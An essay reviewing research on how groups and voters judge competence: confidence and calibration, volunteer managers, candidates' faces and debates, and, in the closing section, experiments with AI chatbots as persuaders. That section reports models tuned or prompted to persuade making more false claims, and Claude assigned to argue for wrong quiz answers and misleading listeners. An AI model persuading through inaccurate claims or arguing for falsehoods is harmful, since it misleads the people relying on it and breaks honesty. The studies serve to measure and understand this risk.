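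Random assignment gives better evidence of cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *Appearances Really Count When Rising to the Top* describes an experiment in which Kilduff put some people into a "promotion-focused" state of mind, in which they think about what they hope to achieve, before they joined a group. The group then had twenty minutes to rank thirteen items by their importance to a new company. The promotion-focused members gained more status than members in other states of mind, and their colleagues thought they had shown more initiative. Because they were chosen at random, they should have been no more able than the others on average.

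In *Signaling with babble?* (2025), Andrew Loignon and colleagues tested the babble hypothesis on a different task, observing 38 teams with more than 190 members on a simulated climb of Mount Everest. On average, people who spoke more again seemed more like leaders. The study also suggests that groups interpret the same amount of talking differently in men and women. If so, a woman who knows the route may get less credit for explaining it, and the group may overlook her knowledge.

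### People who volunteer to lead

None of these groups had to live under the leader they picked. In *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) measured how well people led, but did not let anyone vote. They recruited 555 people at the University of Essex, mostly graduate students, and asked each how much they wanted to be a manager on a scale from 1 to 10. In 20 of the 39 sessions, those who most wanted to be managers got the job, and in the other 19, a lottery decided. Managers and workers earned the same on average.

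Each manager led four teams in turn, each with two randomly assigned workers. A team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and verbal problems, and its score was its result on the type it did worst on. The manager could see how each worker had previously scored on such problems, and decided who worked on what. Bad managers left people working on a type of problem where the team was already well ahead. Because managers changed teams, Weidmann and colleagues could separate a manager's contribution from the luck of having clever workers. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.23 standard deviations.

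Teams under volunteers scored 0.125 standard deviations lower than teams under managers chosen by lot. The gap is small enough that, if scores are normally distributed, a volunteer's team would beat a lottery manager's team about 46 per cent of the time. It is also uncertain (*p* = 0.09), and it shrinks to about 0.10 standard deviations when the researchers adjust for the teams' abilities. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treats the 728 teams as independent even though each manager led up to four of them and the selection rule applied to whole sessions. The safest conclusion is that volunteers did no better than people picked at random, some of whom had not wanted the job.

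Fortune China (2024) reports that 55 per cent of the volunteers nevertheless thought they had done better than the other managers, compared with 38 per cent of those chosen by lot. Extraverts, risk-takers and men were the most eager to manage. But volunteers who described themselves as outgoing and politically skilled tended to manage worse, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.26. Among the managers chosen by lot, the same correlations were close to zero. This difference would be expected if some people put themselves forward because they are able and others because they are self-assured, as in the earlier example of candidates drawn from the top tenth of citizens. However, each group had fewer than a hundred managers, so the difference could be due to chance, and the managers' ratings of their own political skill may not match their actual skill.

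The experiment also compares ways of choosing a leader, which is needed to show that one way produces worse leaders than another. Tests of reasoning and of allocating workers to tasks predicted who would manage well. Weidmann and colleagues estimate that managers chosen by the allocation test would be about 0.6 standard deviations better at managing than volunteers. Managing was therefore a real skill, as Plato supposed, and strangers could measure it with a short test. On these figures, Athens lost little by drawing lots instead of asking for volunteers. It might have gained from an examination, though its citizens would have had to agree on what to test.

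### Confidence, and what happens after a mistake

Listeners also have to decide how far to trust a speaker's confidence. In ordinary life it is often a reasonable cue, since people tend to be more confident about things they know. But the correlation is sometimes weak, and a speaker who wants influence can sound confident about anything.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), studied how being wrong affects a confident speaker's credibility. The British Psychological Society describes one experiment in which 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. The readers at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the readers found the uncertain witness more credible.

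This reversal makes sense. Suppose half of all witnesses say they are certain only when they have good reason to be, and are then right 95 per cent of the time. The other half, the bluffers, always say they are certain and are right 60 per cent of the time. Before any mistake, a confident statement has a 78 per cent chance of being true. Once a witness has been confidently wrong, there is an 89 per cent chance that he is a bluffer, and the chance that his next confident statement is true drops to 64 per cent. A witness who admitted that he was unsure has given no sign of bluffing. A witness's credibility therefore depends on his *calibration*, meaning how well his confidence matches his accuracy.

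Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how well this protects listeners who have to discover the mistakes themselves. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, and accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $100. After each guess, they received advice and could revise their answer. They believed the adviser had seen a full-length picture, but the experimenters had invented him. He expressed either about 95 per cent or about 30 per cent confidence, and his advice was either always right or always wrong by at least twenty pounds.

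In the first study, 184 people learned the right answer after each guess. They rated the confident adviser who was always right 4.0 out of 5 for credibility and the confident adviser who was always wrong 2.2. The inaccurate adviser who had admitted his doubts got 2.8.

The second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Some participants learned after each guess how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could pay to find out. The table shows how far people moved from their first guess towards the adviser's, where 0 means they ignored him and 1 means they adopted his figure.

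| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Did the adviser's accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Yes: 0.82 if accurate, 0.53 if not |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | No: 0.77 if accurate, 0.79 if not |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not significantly |

With free feedback, the small advantage of confidence could be due to chance. Without feedback, people adopted the confident adviser's figure almost entirely, whether he was right or wrong.

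People who could buy feedback had to give up one of a possible two lottery tickets for each photograph. Of those with a confident adviser, 35 per cent ever bought feedback, compared with 53 per cent of those with an unconfident one. Confidence thus made people both follow an ignorant adviser more and check him less. The confident adviser had about twice as much influence as the unconfident one among people who never bought feedback, but confidence made no difference among those who did. However, people who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with.

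Competition seems to make this worse, although Milgrom and Roberts hoped it would protect naive listeners. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore had people sell advice. The sellers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and they became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers. A rival adviser who knows no more than the first has no further evidence to offer and can only claim to be more certain.

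Speakers have a reason to be careful when they expect listeners to remember their mistakes. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) gave leaders private information about a joint investment that often benefited the leaders more than their followers. The leaders sometimes did not recommend it, even when they might have profited, because they wanted to protect their credibility.

Voters rarely get the kind of feedback that worked in Sah's experiment. Her participants saw the right answer within moments and nobody could dispute it, whereas voters may wait years for results and never see what the rejected candidate would have done. Politicians also seldom state their confidence in a form anyone can check, though Cleon's promise about Sphacteria was an exception. Voters also have less reason to check than someone guessing weights, because checking takes at least as much effort and a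 single vote almost never changes the result.

### From small groups to electorates

The tasks in these experiments, such as guessing a stranger's weight or solving a maths problem, have right answers. The results therefore apply best to the parts of government that resemble shipbuilding, and less to deciding what a city should aim at. The participants were also mainly students who had met that day and had little at stake. Voters may have watched a candidate hold several offices over twenty years, and parties have usually removed some of the worst candidates before anyone votes.

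A large electorate can cancel out individual mistakes if people make different ones, but a confident manner affects most listeners in the same direction. Suppose it gives each voter a 55 per cent chance of preferring the worse of two candidates. If voters decide independently, a group of three will choose the worse candidate 57 per cent of the time, and an electorate of 1,001 will do so more than 99 per cent of the time. If each voter instead has a 55 per cent chance of preferring the better candidate, the larger group will choose the better one more than 99 per cent of the time. A bias too small to matter much in a laboratory group could therefore decide an election if other information does not outweigh it.

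Some evidence suggests that short tasks can measure lasting abilities. The journal version of *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who managed well in the laboratory received more promotions in their real jobs. In a separate study of retail stores, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a store's annual sales by $4.1 million, or 25 per cent. Unlike an elected ruler, however, a store manager can be judged by sales and does not have to win customers' votes. In the laboratory, Weidmann and colleagues could identify good managers only by randomly assigning each one to several teams and comparing the results. A country has one government at a time, so it cannot compare a ruler's results across several populations before deciding whether to keep him.

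## Election studies of appearance and competence

Researchers have found it much easier to measure how candidates look than how well they argue or govern, so most election studies of presentation cues concern faces. Plato worried much more about the persuasive speaking that Gorgias taught than about appearance. But people can judge a face without knowing anything about government, so these studies at least show whether one such cue is associated with success in real elections.

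### Picking winners from photographs

In the best-known study, from 2005, the psychologist Alexander Todorov and three colleagues showed people black-and-white photographs of the winner and the runner-up in races for the US Congress and asked which looked more competent. They excluded a participant's answer for any pair in which he or she recognised either face. The candidate most participants chose won 71.6 per cent of 95 Senate races and 66.8 per cent of 600 House races. For the 2004 elections, the researchers collected answers before polling day, and the candidate most participants chose won 22 of 32 Senate races (68.8 per cent). Forty other people saw each pair of Senate candidates for one second, and their choices matched 67.6 per cent of the results.

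Participants' ratings of how intelligent or leaderlike a candidate looked also predicted votes, much as ratings of competence did, but ratings of honesty, likeability and charisma did not. So voters seem to want the right quality in a politician, competence, even if a photograph is poor evidence of it.

These percentages describe the majority view of a panel. Olivola and Todorov (2010), in their review *Elected in 100 milliseconds*, put the accuracy of a single judge at about 56 per cent. Accuracy rises as researchers add judges, but hardly at all beyond about forty. If judges made independent mistakes, a panel of 41 would be right about 78 per cent of the time, and larger panels would do better still. Real panels stop improving at around 70 per cent because most people get the same impression from the same face, and in about three races out of ten most judges favour the loser. In House races,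 predicting that the incumbent would win would have been far more accurate than judging the photographs, since well over nine in ten incumbents who stood in those years won.

Studies with foreign judges make it unlikely that the whole explanation is that Americans had seen their senators on the news, forgotten it, and mistaken familiarity for competence. Olivola and Todorov describe a study by Chappell Lawson and Gabriel Lenz in which Americans judged the faces of Mexican politicians, and their judgements accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in vote shares. In another study, people outside Finland predicted Finnish election results.

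In *Predicting Elections*, Antonakis and Dalgas asked children to judge candidates from the run-off round of the 2002 French parliamentary elections. They used 57 pairs of candidates, and in every pair the incumbent had lost. At a Swiss university's open days, 681 children aged 5 to 13 played a computer game about sailing from Troy to Ithaca, and each then chose one of two photographed candidates as captain for another voyage. They picked the election winner 64 per cent of the time. The often-quoted figure of 71 per cent comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other variables. Swiss students who were asked which candidate looked more competent, more intelligent and the better leader did slightly worse, at 60 per cent.

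Plato compared citizens to boys judging between a cook and a doctor, and in this experiment adults did choose much as children did. But the adults saw only faces, so they could not use the experience that normally sets them apart from children. Antonakis and Dalgas begin with Plato's ship and treat its tall, strong, half-deaf captain as the kind of ruler a crew chooses for his looks, although in the *Republic* he already owns the ship and nobody chooses him.

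### Which faces win

Apparent competence has predicted votes more consistently than any other trait, but the pattern varies with place and candidates. *Predicting Election Outcomes from Positive and Negative Trait Assessments of Candidate Images* (2010) confirms the result for competence and adds that candidates who looked physically threatening lost 65 per cent of their races. Attractive candidates also tended to lose, mainly because some of them looked incompetent. In Britain, however, Mattes and Milazzo's *Pretty Faces, Marginal Races* found that attractiveness was the better predictor in closely fought seats, and competence in safe ones.

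Most of these studies used pairs of men. *Differences in Appearance-Based Trait Inferences for Male and Female Political Candidates* covers 91 state and local races in the United States, including some between two women or between a woman and a man. The more competent-looking man usually beat another man, but between two women attractiveness was the best predictor of who won. When a woman faced a man, looking more competent than her opponent was an especially good sign for her. Some of these differences could easily be due to chance, because the study divided only 91 races among three kinds of contest and tested several traits in each. The result for competence deserves more trust because it has been found in several countries.

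A candidate's photograph also shows his hair and clothes, and reflects how much he spent on photography. Cheung and Jintcharadze (2023), in *Effects of masculinity vs. femininity on competence judgement of politician faces*, removed these cues by building hairless computer models of 48 white male American politicians, in 24 pairs of winners and losers. They preregistered their four experiments and recruited British participants, who were unlikely to know the candidates. The table gives the results for people who guessed the winners before doing anything else.

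| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original portraits | 56.8% |
| Computer models of the faces | 55.7% |
| Winners made more masculine, losers more feminine | 59.3% |
| Winners made more feminine, losers more masculine | 51.2% |

The last figure is no better than chance. A fairly small change to a man's features, which could hardly have affected his ability to govern, removed his advantage. The experiments had hundreds of participants but covered only 24 elections, which Cheung and Jintcharadze chose partly because the portraits suited the software. They are good evidence of how people read faces, but weaker evidence of how often faces predict election results.

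### Ten seconds of a debate

Benjamin and Shapiro, in *Thin-Slice Forecasts of Gubernatorial Elections*, came closer to studying rhetoric by using video of candidates speaking. They took ten-second clips from televised debates in 58 elections for state governor between 1988 and 2002, and showed them without sound to 264 people, nearly all Harvard students. Both candidates' clips came from the same debate, so the lighting and camera work were the same. On average, 58 per cent of participants guessed the winner, and the share who expected the Democrat to win accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in the Democrat's actual vote.

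To measure the size of this effect, they predicted each election from the pattern in the other 57, using different kinds of information. None of the economic models, based on factors such as income and unemployment, explained as much as 10 per cent of the variation. The students' guesses explained about 20 per cent, incumbency 23 per cent, and campaign spending 33 per cent. Incumbency, spending and the state's past voting together explained 36 per cent, and adding the students' guesses raised that by only about two percentage points. Much of the information in the clips may therefore overlap with advantages that candidates already had, though donors may also give more to candidates with an appealing manner.

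In the first round of the study, participants watched some clips in silence, some with full sound and some with sound filtered to keep the tone of voice but make the words unintelligible. They guessed the winner 57 per cent of the time with silent or filtered clips and 53 per cent when they could hear the words. But sound made them more confident and helped them tell which candidate was the Democrat, which they could not do from the silent clips.

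The drop from 57 to 53 per cent rests on 33 elections and is not statistically reliable in a comparison across elections. Even if it is real, it doesn't show that voters ignore what candidates say. Ten seconds is too short to set out an argument, and voters in a governor's race have months to hear one. The students were also guessing how other people had voted, in states where they had not grown up. A phrase that told them a candidate was conservative may have misled them about how he would do in Kansas. The experiment shows that hearing candidates for a few seconds adds little to watching them for a few seconds, but it didn't test the effect of a whole speech.

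### Whether looks win votes

If parties can recruit better-looking candidates for the seats they expect to win, looks will predict results even when voters don't care about them. Suppose challengers have a 40 per cent chance of winning in each of 100 races and a 5 per cent chance in each of another 100. If the challenger is better-looking than the incumbent in 60 races in the first group and 40 in the second, the better-looking candidate will win about 107 of the 200 races, even though looks changed no votes.

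Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, measured the facial competence of 972 candidates for Congress and found that the party out of office ran more competent-looking candidates in more competitive races. After accounting for the closeness of the race and voters' party loyalties, they estimated that a Senate challenger's face made a difference of about 4 percentage points among independent voters and 1 to 3 points among partisans. A different face would not have changed whether the challenger beat the incumbent in any of the 99 Senate elections they studied. They published a correction in 2010, so it is safer to treat these figures as rough.

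Benjamin and Shapiro looked for the same pattern in governors' races and did not find it: the students' guesses did not match the previous election's results, as they should have if parties had saved their most appealing candidates for favourable states. They point out that selection can hide an effect of looks. A plain candidate who has won his party's nomination probably has some other strength, which will help him against a handsome opponent. The earlier example of candidates drawn from the top tenth of citizens worked the same way.

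Another test is to compare voters who have seen the candidates with voters who hardly have. If candidates with a favourable appearance did better only because they ran in favourable seats, they should do better with both groups. Lenz and Lawson (2011) found that appearance mattered most to people who watched a lot of television and knew little about politics, which is hard to explain by the choice of candidates alone. Heavy viewers may differ from other voters in ways the researchers did not measure, but the finding fits Plato's worry well, since the people who relied on appearance had the least other information to use.

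In 2017, Lenz published an experiment with Douglas Ahler, Jack Citrin and Michael Dougal. Shortly before real primary and general elections, they asked voters to fill in a ballot, randomly choosing which voters saw photographs of the candidates on it. The photographs raised support for the better-looking candidates. Both groups chose among the same candidates, so party recruitment and the candidates' other strengths cannot explain the difference. Well-informed voters seemed unaffected in general elections, but in primaries the photographs influenced even well-informed and strongly partisan voters, presumably because all the candidates belong to the same party and voters cannot use party labels to choose between them. The effect may be smaller where ballots carry only names, because a photograph on the ballot reminds voters of the candidate's face as they choose.

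Voters with more income and education can be more influenced by politicians' looks than other voters are. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Higher social class voters prioritize competence and rely more on facial cues*, describes studies by Fabienne Unkelbach and colleagues in Germany. In a representative survey of 2,239 people, those with more income and education attached more importance to competence in politicians. In three experiments, participants saw portraits of unknown Swiss members of parliament and said how likely they would be to vote for them. Participants preferred competent-looking politicians, and those of higher social class did so more strongly.

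This result is compatible with the finding about ill-informed television viewers because the two measure different things. Unkelbach's participants had only a portrait to judge by, so her experiments measure how much people want a ruler who seems competent. A well-informed voter in a real election can want this just as much and find better evidence of competence than a face. The findings would conflict only if educated voters kept relying on faces after learning about the candidates' records, which these experiments did not test.

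### Nixon on the radio

The first televised debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, in September 1960, supposedly separated the effect of appearance from that of argument on a national scale. Nixon had recently been in hospital and looked pale and tired next to Kennedy. According to the usual story, people who watched the debate thought Kennedy had won, while people who heard it on the radio thought Nixon had. If that is true, Nixon made the better case and lost because of his appearance.

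The story depends heavily on a single survey by the market research company Sindlinger, in which radio listeners favoured Nixon by roughly two to one. In a 1987 article, David Vancil and Sue Pendell showed that the survey is weak evidence. Only 282 of the more than 2,000 people surveyed had listened on the radio, and nobody recorded which candidate they had preferred beforehand. By 1960 most American homes had a television. Those who still relied on radio were probably more rural and more often Protestant than the viewers, and many rural Protestants distrusted Kennedy because he was a Catholic. The radio listeners might well have favoured Nixon even if they had watched.

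James Druckman avoided this difficulty in an experiment published in 2003. He randomly assigned people to watch the debate or only listen to it, so the two groups should have had similar politics. Viewers were more likely than listeners to think that Kennedy had won, and they gave more weight to the candidates' personal qualities. The debate was forty years old, so participants presumably knew what became of both men, but that was equally true of both groups.

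The pictures probably helped Kennedy, although the famous survey is poor evidence for it. But this doesn't show that the listeners judged better. Druckman found that viewers learned more from the debate than listeners did, much as students learned more from Dr Fox's lively lectures than from dull ones. A candidate's composure under pressure may also be relevant to the presidency, although Nixon's sweating was a bad measure of it because he was under hot lights and had left hospital only a few weeks earlier. Druckman also asked participants who had won the debate, not whom they would vote for.

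### How many votes a debate moves

Televised debates come closer than photographs to what Plato had in mind, since the candidates speak for an hour or more and can answer each other. Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons measured their effect in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (2023), using surveys from 62 elections in ten countries since 1952. Respondents said how they meant to vote when interviewed at various points in the campaign, and after the election they said how they had voted. If a debate helps voters decide, people interviewed just after it should stick to their stated choice more often than people interviewed just before.

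Le Pennec and Pons studied 56 debates and found no effect on how voters made up their minds. Their measure would have shown a change of mind in either direction, so the result doesn't simply reflect some debates helping the left and others the right. Between 17 and 29 per cent of voters still settled on their final choice during the last two months of the campaign, and as they did so they changed their beliefs about the candidates and about which issues mattered most. Other sources, such as news coverage and conversation, seem to have influenced them.

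This counts against the idea that a brilliant speaker can win a modern election in an evening, as Gorgias claimed he could win the post of public physician. Athenians voted straight after the speeches, while television audiences have days or weeks for the impression to fade and for opponents to reply. Most viewers also already support a party. But candidates in a national debate have usually beaten many rivals for their place. If parties nominate only good speakers, the two candidates will differ too little in eloquence for the debate to matter, and eloquence will have had its effect earlier, when the nominees were chosen. Le Pennec and Pons's surveys cannot show how large that effect was.

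### Whether competent faces belong to competent people

Todorov and his colleagues wrote in 2005 that there was no good evidence that people who look competent are more competent, and Antonakis and Dalgas cite research in which people could not tell adults' intelligence from their faces. If looks reveal nothing about ability, choosing a leader by face alone is no better than choosing one at random.

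Real voters also use information other than faces, which limits the harm. Suppose they would otherwise choose the abler of two candidates 60 per cent of the time, and that faces decide one race in twenty and are unrelated to ability. The abler candidate then wins 59.5 per cent of the time. Such a cue makes results slightly more random but doesn't favour the incompetent, whereas Plato's cook wins because he offers what is bad for people. The loss would be larger if parties passed over able people to find good-looking ones, and Atkinson and colleagues' finding about competitive races suggests that some parties may be tempted to do so.

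Antonakis and Dalgas argue more broadly that Americans do not elect presidents for their ability. They cite work by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton in which more intelligent presidents tended to rank higher for greatness, with a standardised coefficient of 0.29. They reason that if voters selected for ability, presidents would all be so able that the remaining differences would predict little. But this shows only that voters select imperfectly, because an electorate that often recognised ability and sometimes missed it would still produce presidents who differed enough for intelligence to predict their rankings.

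### The measured ability of politicians

Sweden is one of the few countries with a direct measure of its politicians' ability, because for decades nearly all young men there were assessed for military service at about 18. They took a reasoning test, and a psychologist interviewed them and rated their capacity to lead. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan, Olle Folke, Torsten Persson and Johanna Rickne matched these scores to records of local politicians and members of parliament.

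On both measures, Swedish politicians scored clearly higher than the population they represented. Elected politicians scored higher than unsuccessful nominees, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher still. A privileged upbringing cannot explain this, because politicians also scored higher than their own brothers. Judged by their parents' incomes and occupations, politicians came from all parts of society roughly in proportion to the population, so the parties had not simply recruited from the upper classes.

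The Swedish result is the best evidence against the view that democracies put incompetent people in power. It also differs from the result at the University of Essex, where people who volunteered to manage did no better than people picked at random. Swedish politicians are volunteers too, but parties and voters screen them over several years, and the people who decide on promotions have often worked with them.

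The main difficulty in using Sweden to answer Plato is that Swedish voters choose mainly between parties, and the parties decide the order of the names on their lists. Much of the credit for choosing competent politicians may therefore belong to party members, who could judge whether a colleague understood a budget by watching him prepare it rather than by hearing him speak. They would then be judging on behalf of less informed voters, as Hamilton hoped presidential electors would. The results might be worse in countries where candidates appeal to voters directly, but comparable test scores for their politicians are hard to find.

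Plato would also have objected to the tests. They measured reasoning and leadership in eighteen-year-olds, but a clever man with a strong personality can still know little about public finance or use what he knows for his own benefit. Alcibiades and Critias would probably have scored very well. Nobody tested how persuasive the Swedish politicians were, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the most able candidates were also the best speakers or defeated better ones.

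## Experiments on AI persuaders and their listeners

Researchers can rarely make a human speaker more persuasive without changing other things about the speaker. A chatbot is easier to control. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write from enormous amounts of text. Researchers can give the same model different instructions or extra training, randomly assign listeners to the different versions, and check every factual claim the model makes. They can see whether the changes that make the model more persuasive also make it more accurate, which bears directly on the divergence premise.

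A model may answer a plain question correctly and still say something false when told to persuade, so accuracy isn't quite the same as knowledge. The difference matters little to a listener, because an adviser who knows the truth but doesn't say it is no more useful than an ignorant one.

### More persuasive, less accurate

The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 models. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 positions on public policy. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference in final agreement between its listeners and a control group. Another model with web search then scored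 466,769 factual claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and claims above 50 counted as accurate. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, using figures from the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
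|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in the model's initial training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |

The first three rows concern open models, which the researchers could train themselves. For the second row, they trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade a listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Using personal information about the listener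 added only 0.4 points, though many people had expected it to be a powerful tool.

Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the correlation *r* between persuasiveness and accuracy would be positive among speakers that differ only in size. Selecting replies for their persuasive effect increased persuasion but reduced accuracy, so *r* would be negative among speakers that differ only in how much their replies were selected this way. Paid lessons in speaking could similarly lower *r* among Athenian candidates.

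Telling the models to use facts made them more persuasive than any of the seven other instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. But it lowered the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. That model made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. It may have run out of relevant claims it could make accurately.

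Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effects of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. It would move listeners by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, whereas the average combination made 5.6, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear about three times as many true claims (15.5 instead of 4.7) and about seven times as many false ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

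The false claims were probably a by-product of this abundance and not the reason it persuaded people. Telling one model to invent information made it no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive.

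A persuasive chatbot does not have to be inaccurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 per cent of a persuading chatbot's 12,681 claims counted as accurate on a similar scale. The comparison is rough because that chatbot made only about two claims per message, and the studies used different issues and models.

### Champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several newer models with 295 human persuaders. These were ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In 18,978 typed conversations, 6,923 listeners talked to a person or a machine without being told which. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised on real listeners and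 could win bonuses of £1,000.

On ten questions of British policy, the AI systems moved listeners 6.0 points further than the elite debaters did. They beat the canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work. Even after the debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at important moments, the AI beat them by 4.1 points.

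The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to produce 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI had been winning because it wrote more and replied faster, not because it chose better arguments. The researchers changed length and delay together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

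It also leaves open what would happen if the debates were spoken. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to send a typed message. Much of the AI's lead might then disappear, though people may also absorb less from a fast talker than from text they can reread.

### Counting claims

The longer messages contained more checkable claims. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 per conversation, and restricted ones about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues call this number claim density. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion between groups (*R*² = 0.89), while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 per cent. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers could no longer detect any difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The number of claims also predicted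 persuasion better than the number of words did. In student groups, by contrast, the people who talked longest tended to emerge as leaders.

If listeners rewarded truth, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. But the gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures come from only 13 averages and groups that made more claims generally also made a larger number of accurate ones.

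The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up", so knowing how inaccurate a persuader was would tell us almost nothing about whether the listener felt deceived. Listeners' sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This is close to a direct measurement of the hidden-knowledge premise, at least for listeners who hear one side for a quarter of an hour and have no rival speaker to point out mistakes.

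These results count against Plato's view that speakers win by giving pleasure, since plain information persuaded people more than stories did. They fit better with Socrates' remark that an orator needs only a way to look more knowledgeable than the experts. Supplying facts rapidly would do this well, whether or not the facts are true.

Claim density may not be the cause, because nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closer to isolating the cause by removing one feature at a time from conversations in which AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, with 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, it made little difference whether participants knew that the AI was meant to change their minds, or whether the exchange was presented as a debate. The effect weakened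 greatly only when the AI was told to persuade without facts or arguments.

Facts therefore seem to matter, but more of them may not always help. Halving the length of the AI's replies did not noticeably reduce its effect, and in a second experiment a single message tailored to the participant also worked. Costello's participants had first explained why they believed the theory, so the AI could answer the reasons that mattered to them. A persuader who knows less about his listener may need to try many claims before one works.

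### Advisers who argue for the wrong answer

Political questions have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't score a change of mind about policy as correct or mistaken, as they can with answers to a quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with either a human who was paid for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's AI model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Participants knew that the persuader's advice might not be helpful.

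| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the truth | Correct answers when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly. Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. Listeners would have done better with Claude than alone only if it had argued for the correct answer on more than 55 per cent of questions. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers, but this comparison used the human persuaders from the first experiment rather than random assignment.

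Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that AI systems are equally persuasive whether they lie or tell the truth. In the quiz, however, truth had an advantage, as Aristotle thought, presumably because people who knew the answer were harder to persuade. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15 when it was deceptive, but fewer people could be corrected than misled. Only about 30 people in 100 would have been wrong on their own, and truthful persuasion corrected 41 per cent of them, while deception misled 22 per cent of the 70 or so who would have been right.

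The advantage of being right seems to disappear when listeners know very little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions on physics, logic and probability that students answered correctly only about half the time. On the final question of the first experiment, an AI adviser persuaded 82 per cent of students when it was wrong and 76 per cent when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the experiments, being right made the adviser more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their answers.

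Jones and colleagues also tested whether listeners learn which advisers to trust. Each student discussed five questions with an adviser. When the students saw the correct answer after every conversation, they came to rely much more on an adviser that was always right than on one that was always wrong (67 per cent of the time against 21). Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent, but the difference was not reliable. Sah and colleagues found similar results with advisers who only gave numbers.

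This test was unusually hard for the students. Before the final question, every adviser agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, whether its advice was good or bad. Students therefore couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones by comparing the advice with their own beliefs. They could judge only by the quality of the arguments, which was little help.

Liu's quiz takers knew more and could use their knowledge to judge Claude's advice. Their compliance with its false advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their compliance with its true advice hardly changed. After a question on which they stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their overall compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. So, contrary to the *Charmides*, a listener doesn't have to master a subject to judge an adviser. Knowing a few answers for certain can be enough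 to recognise a bad adviser, if the adviser happens to be wrong about those.

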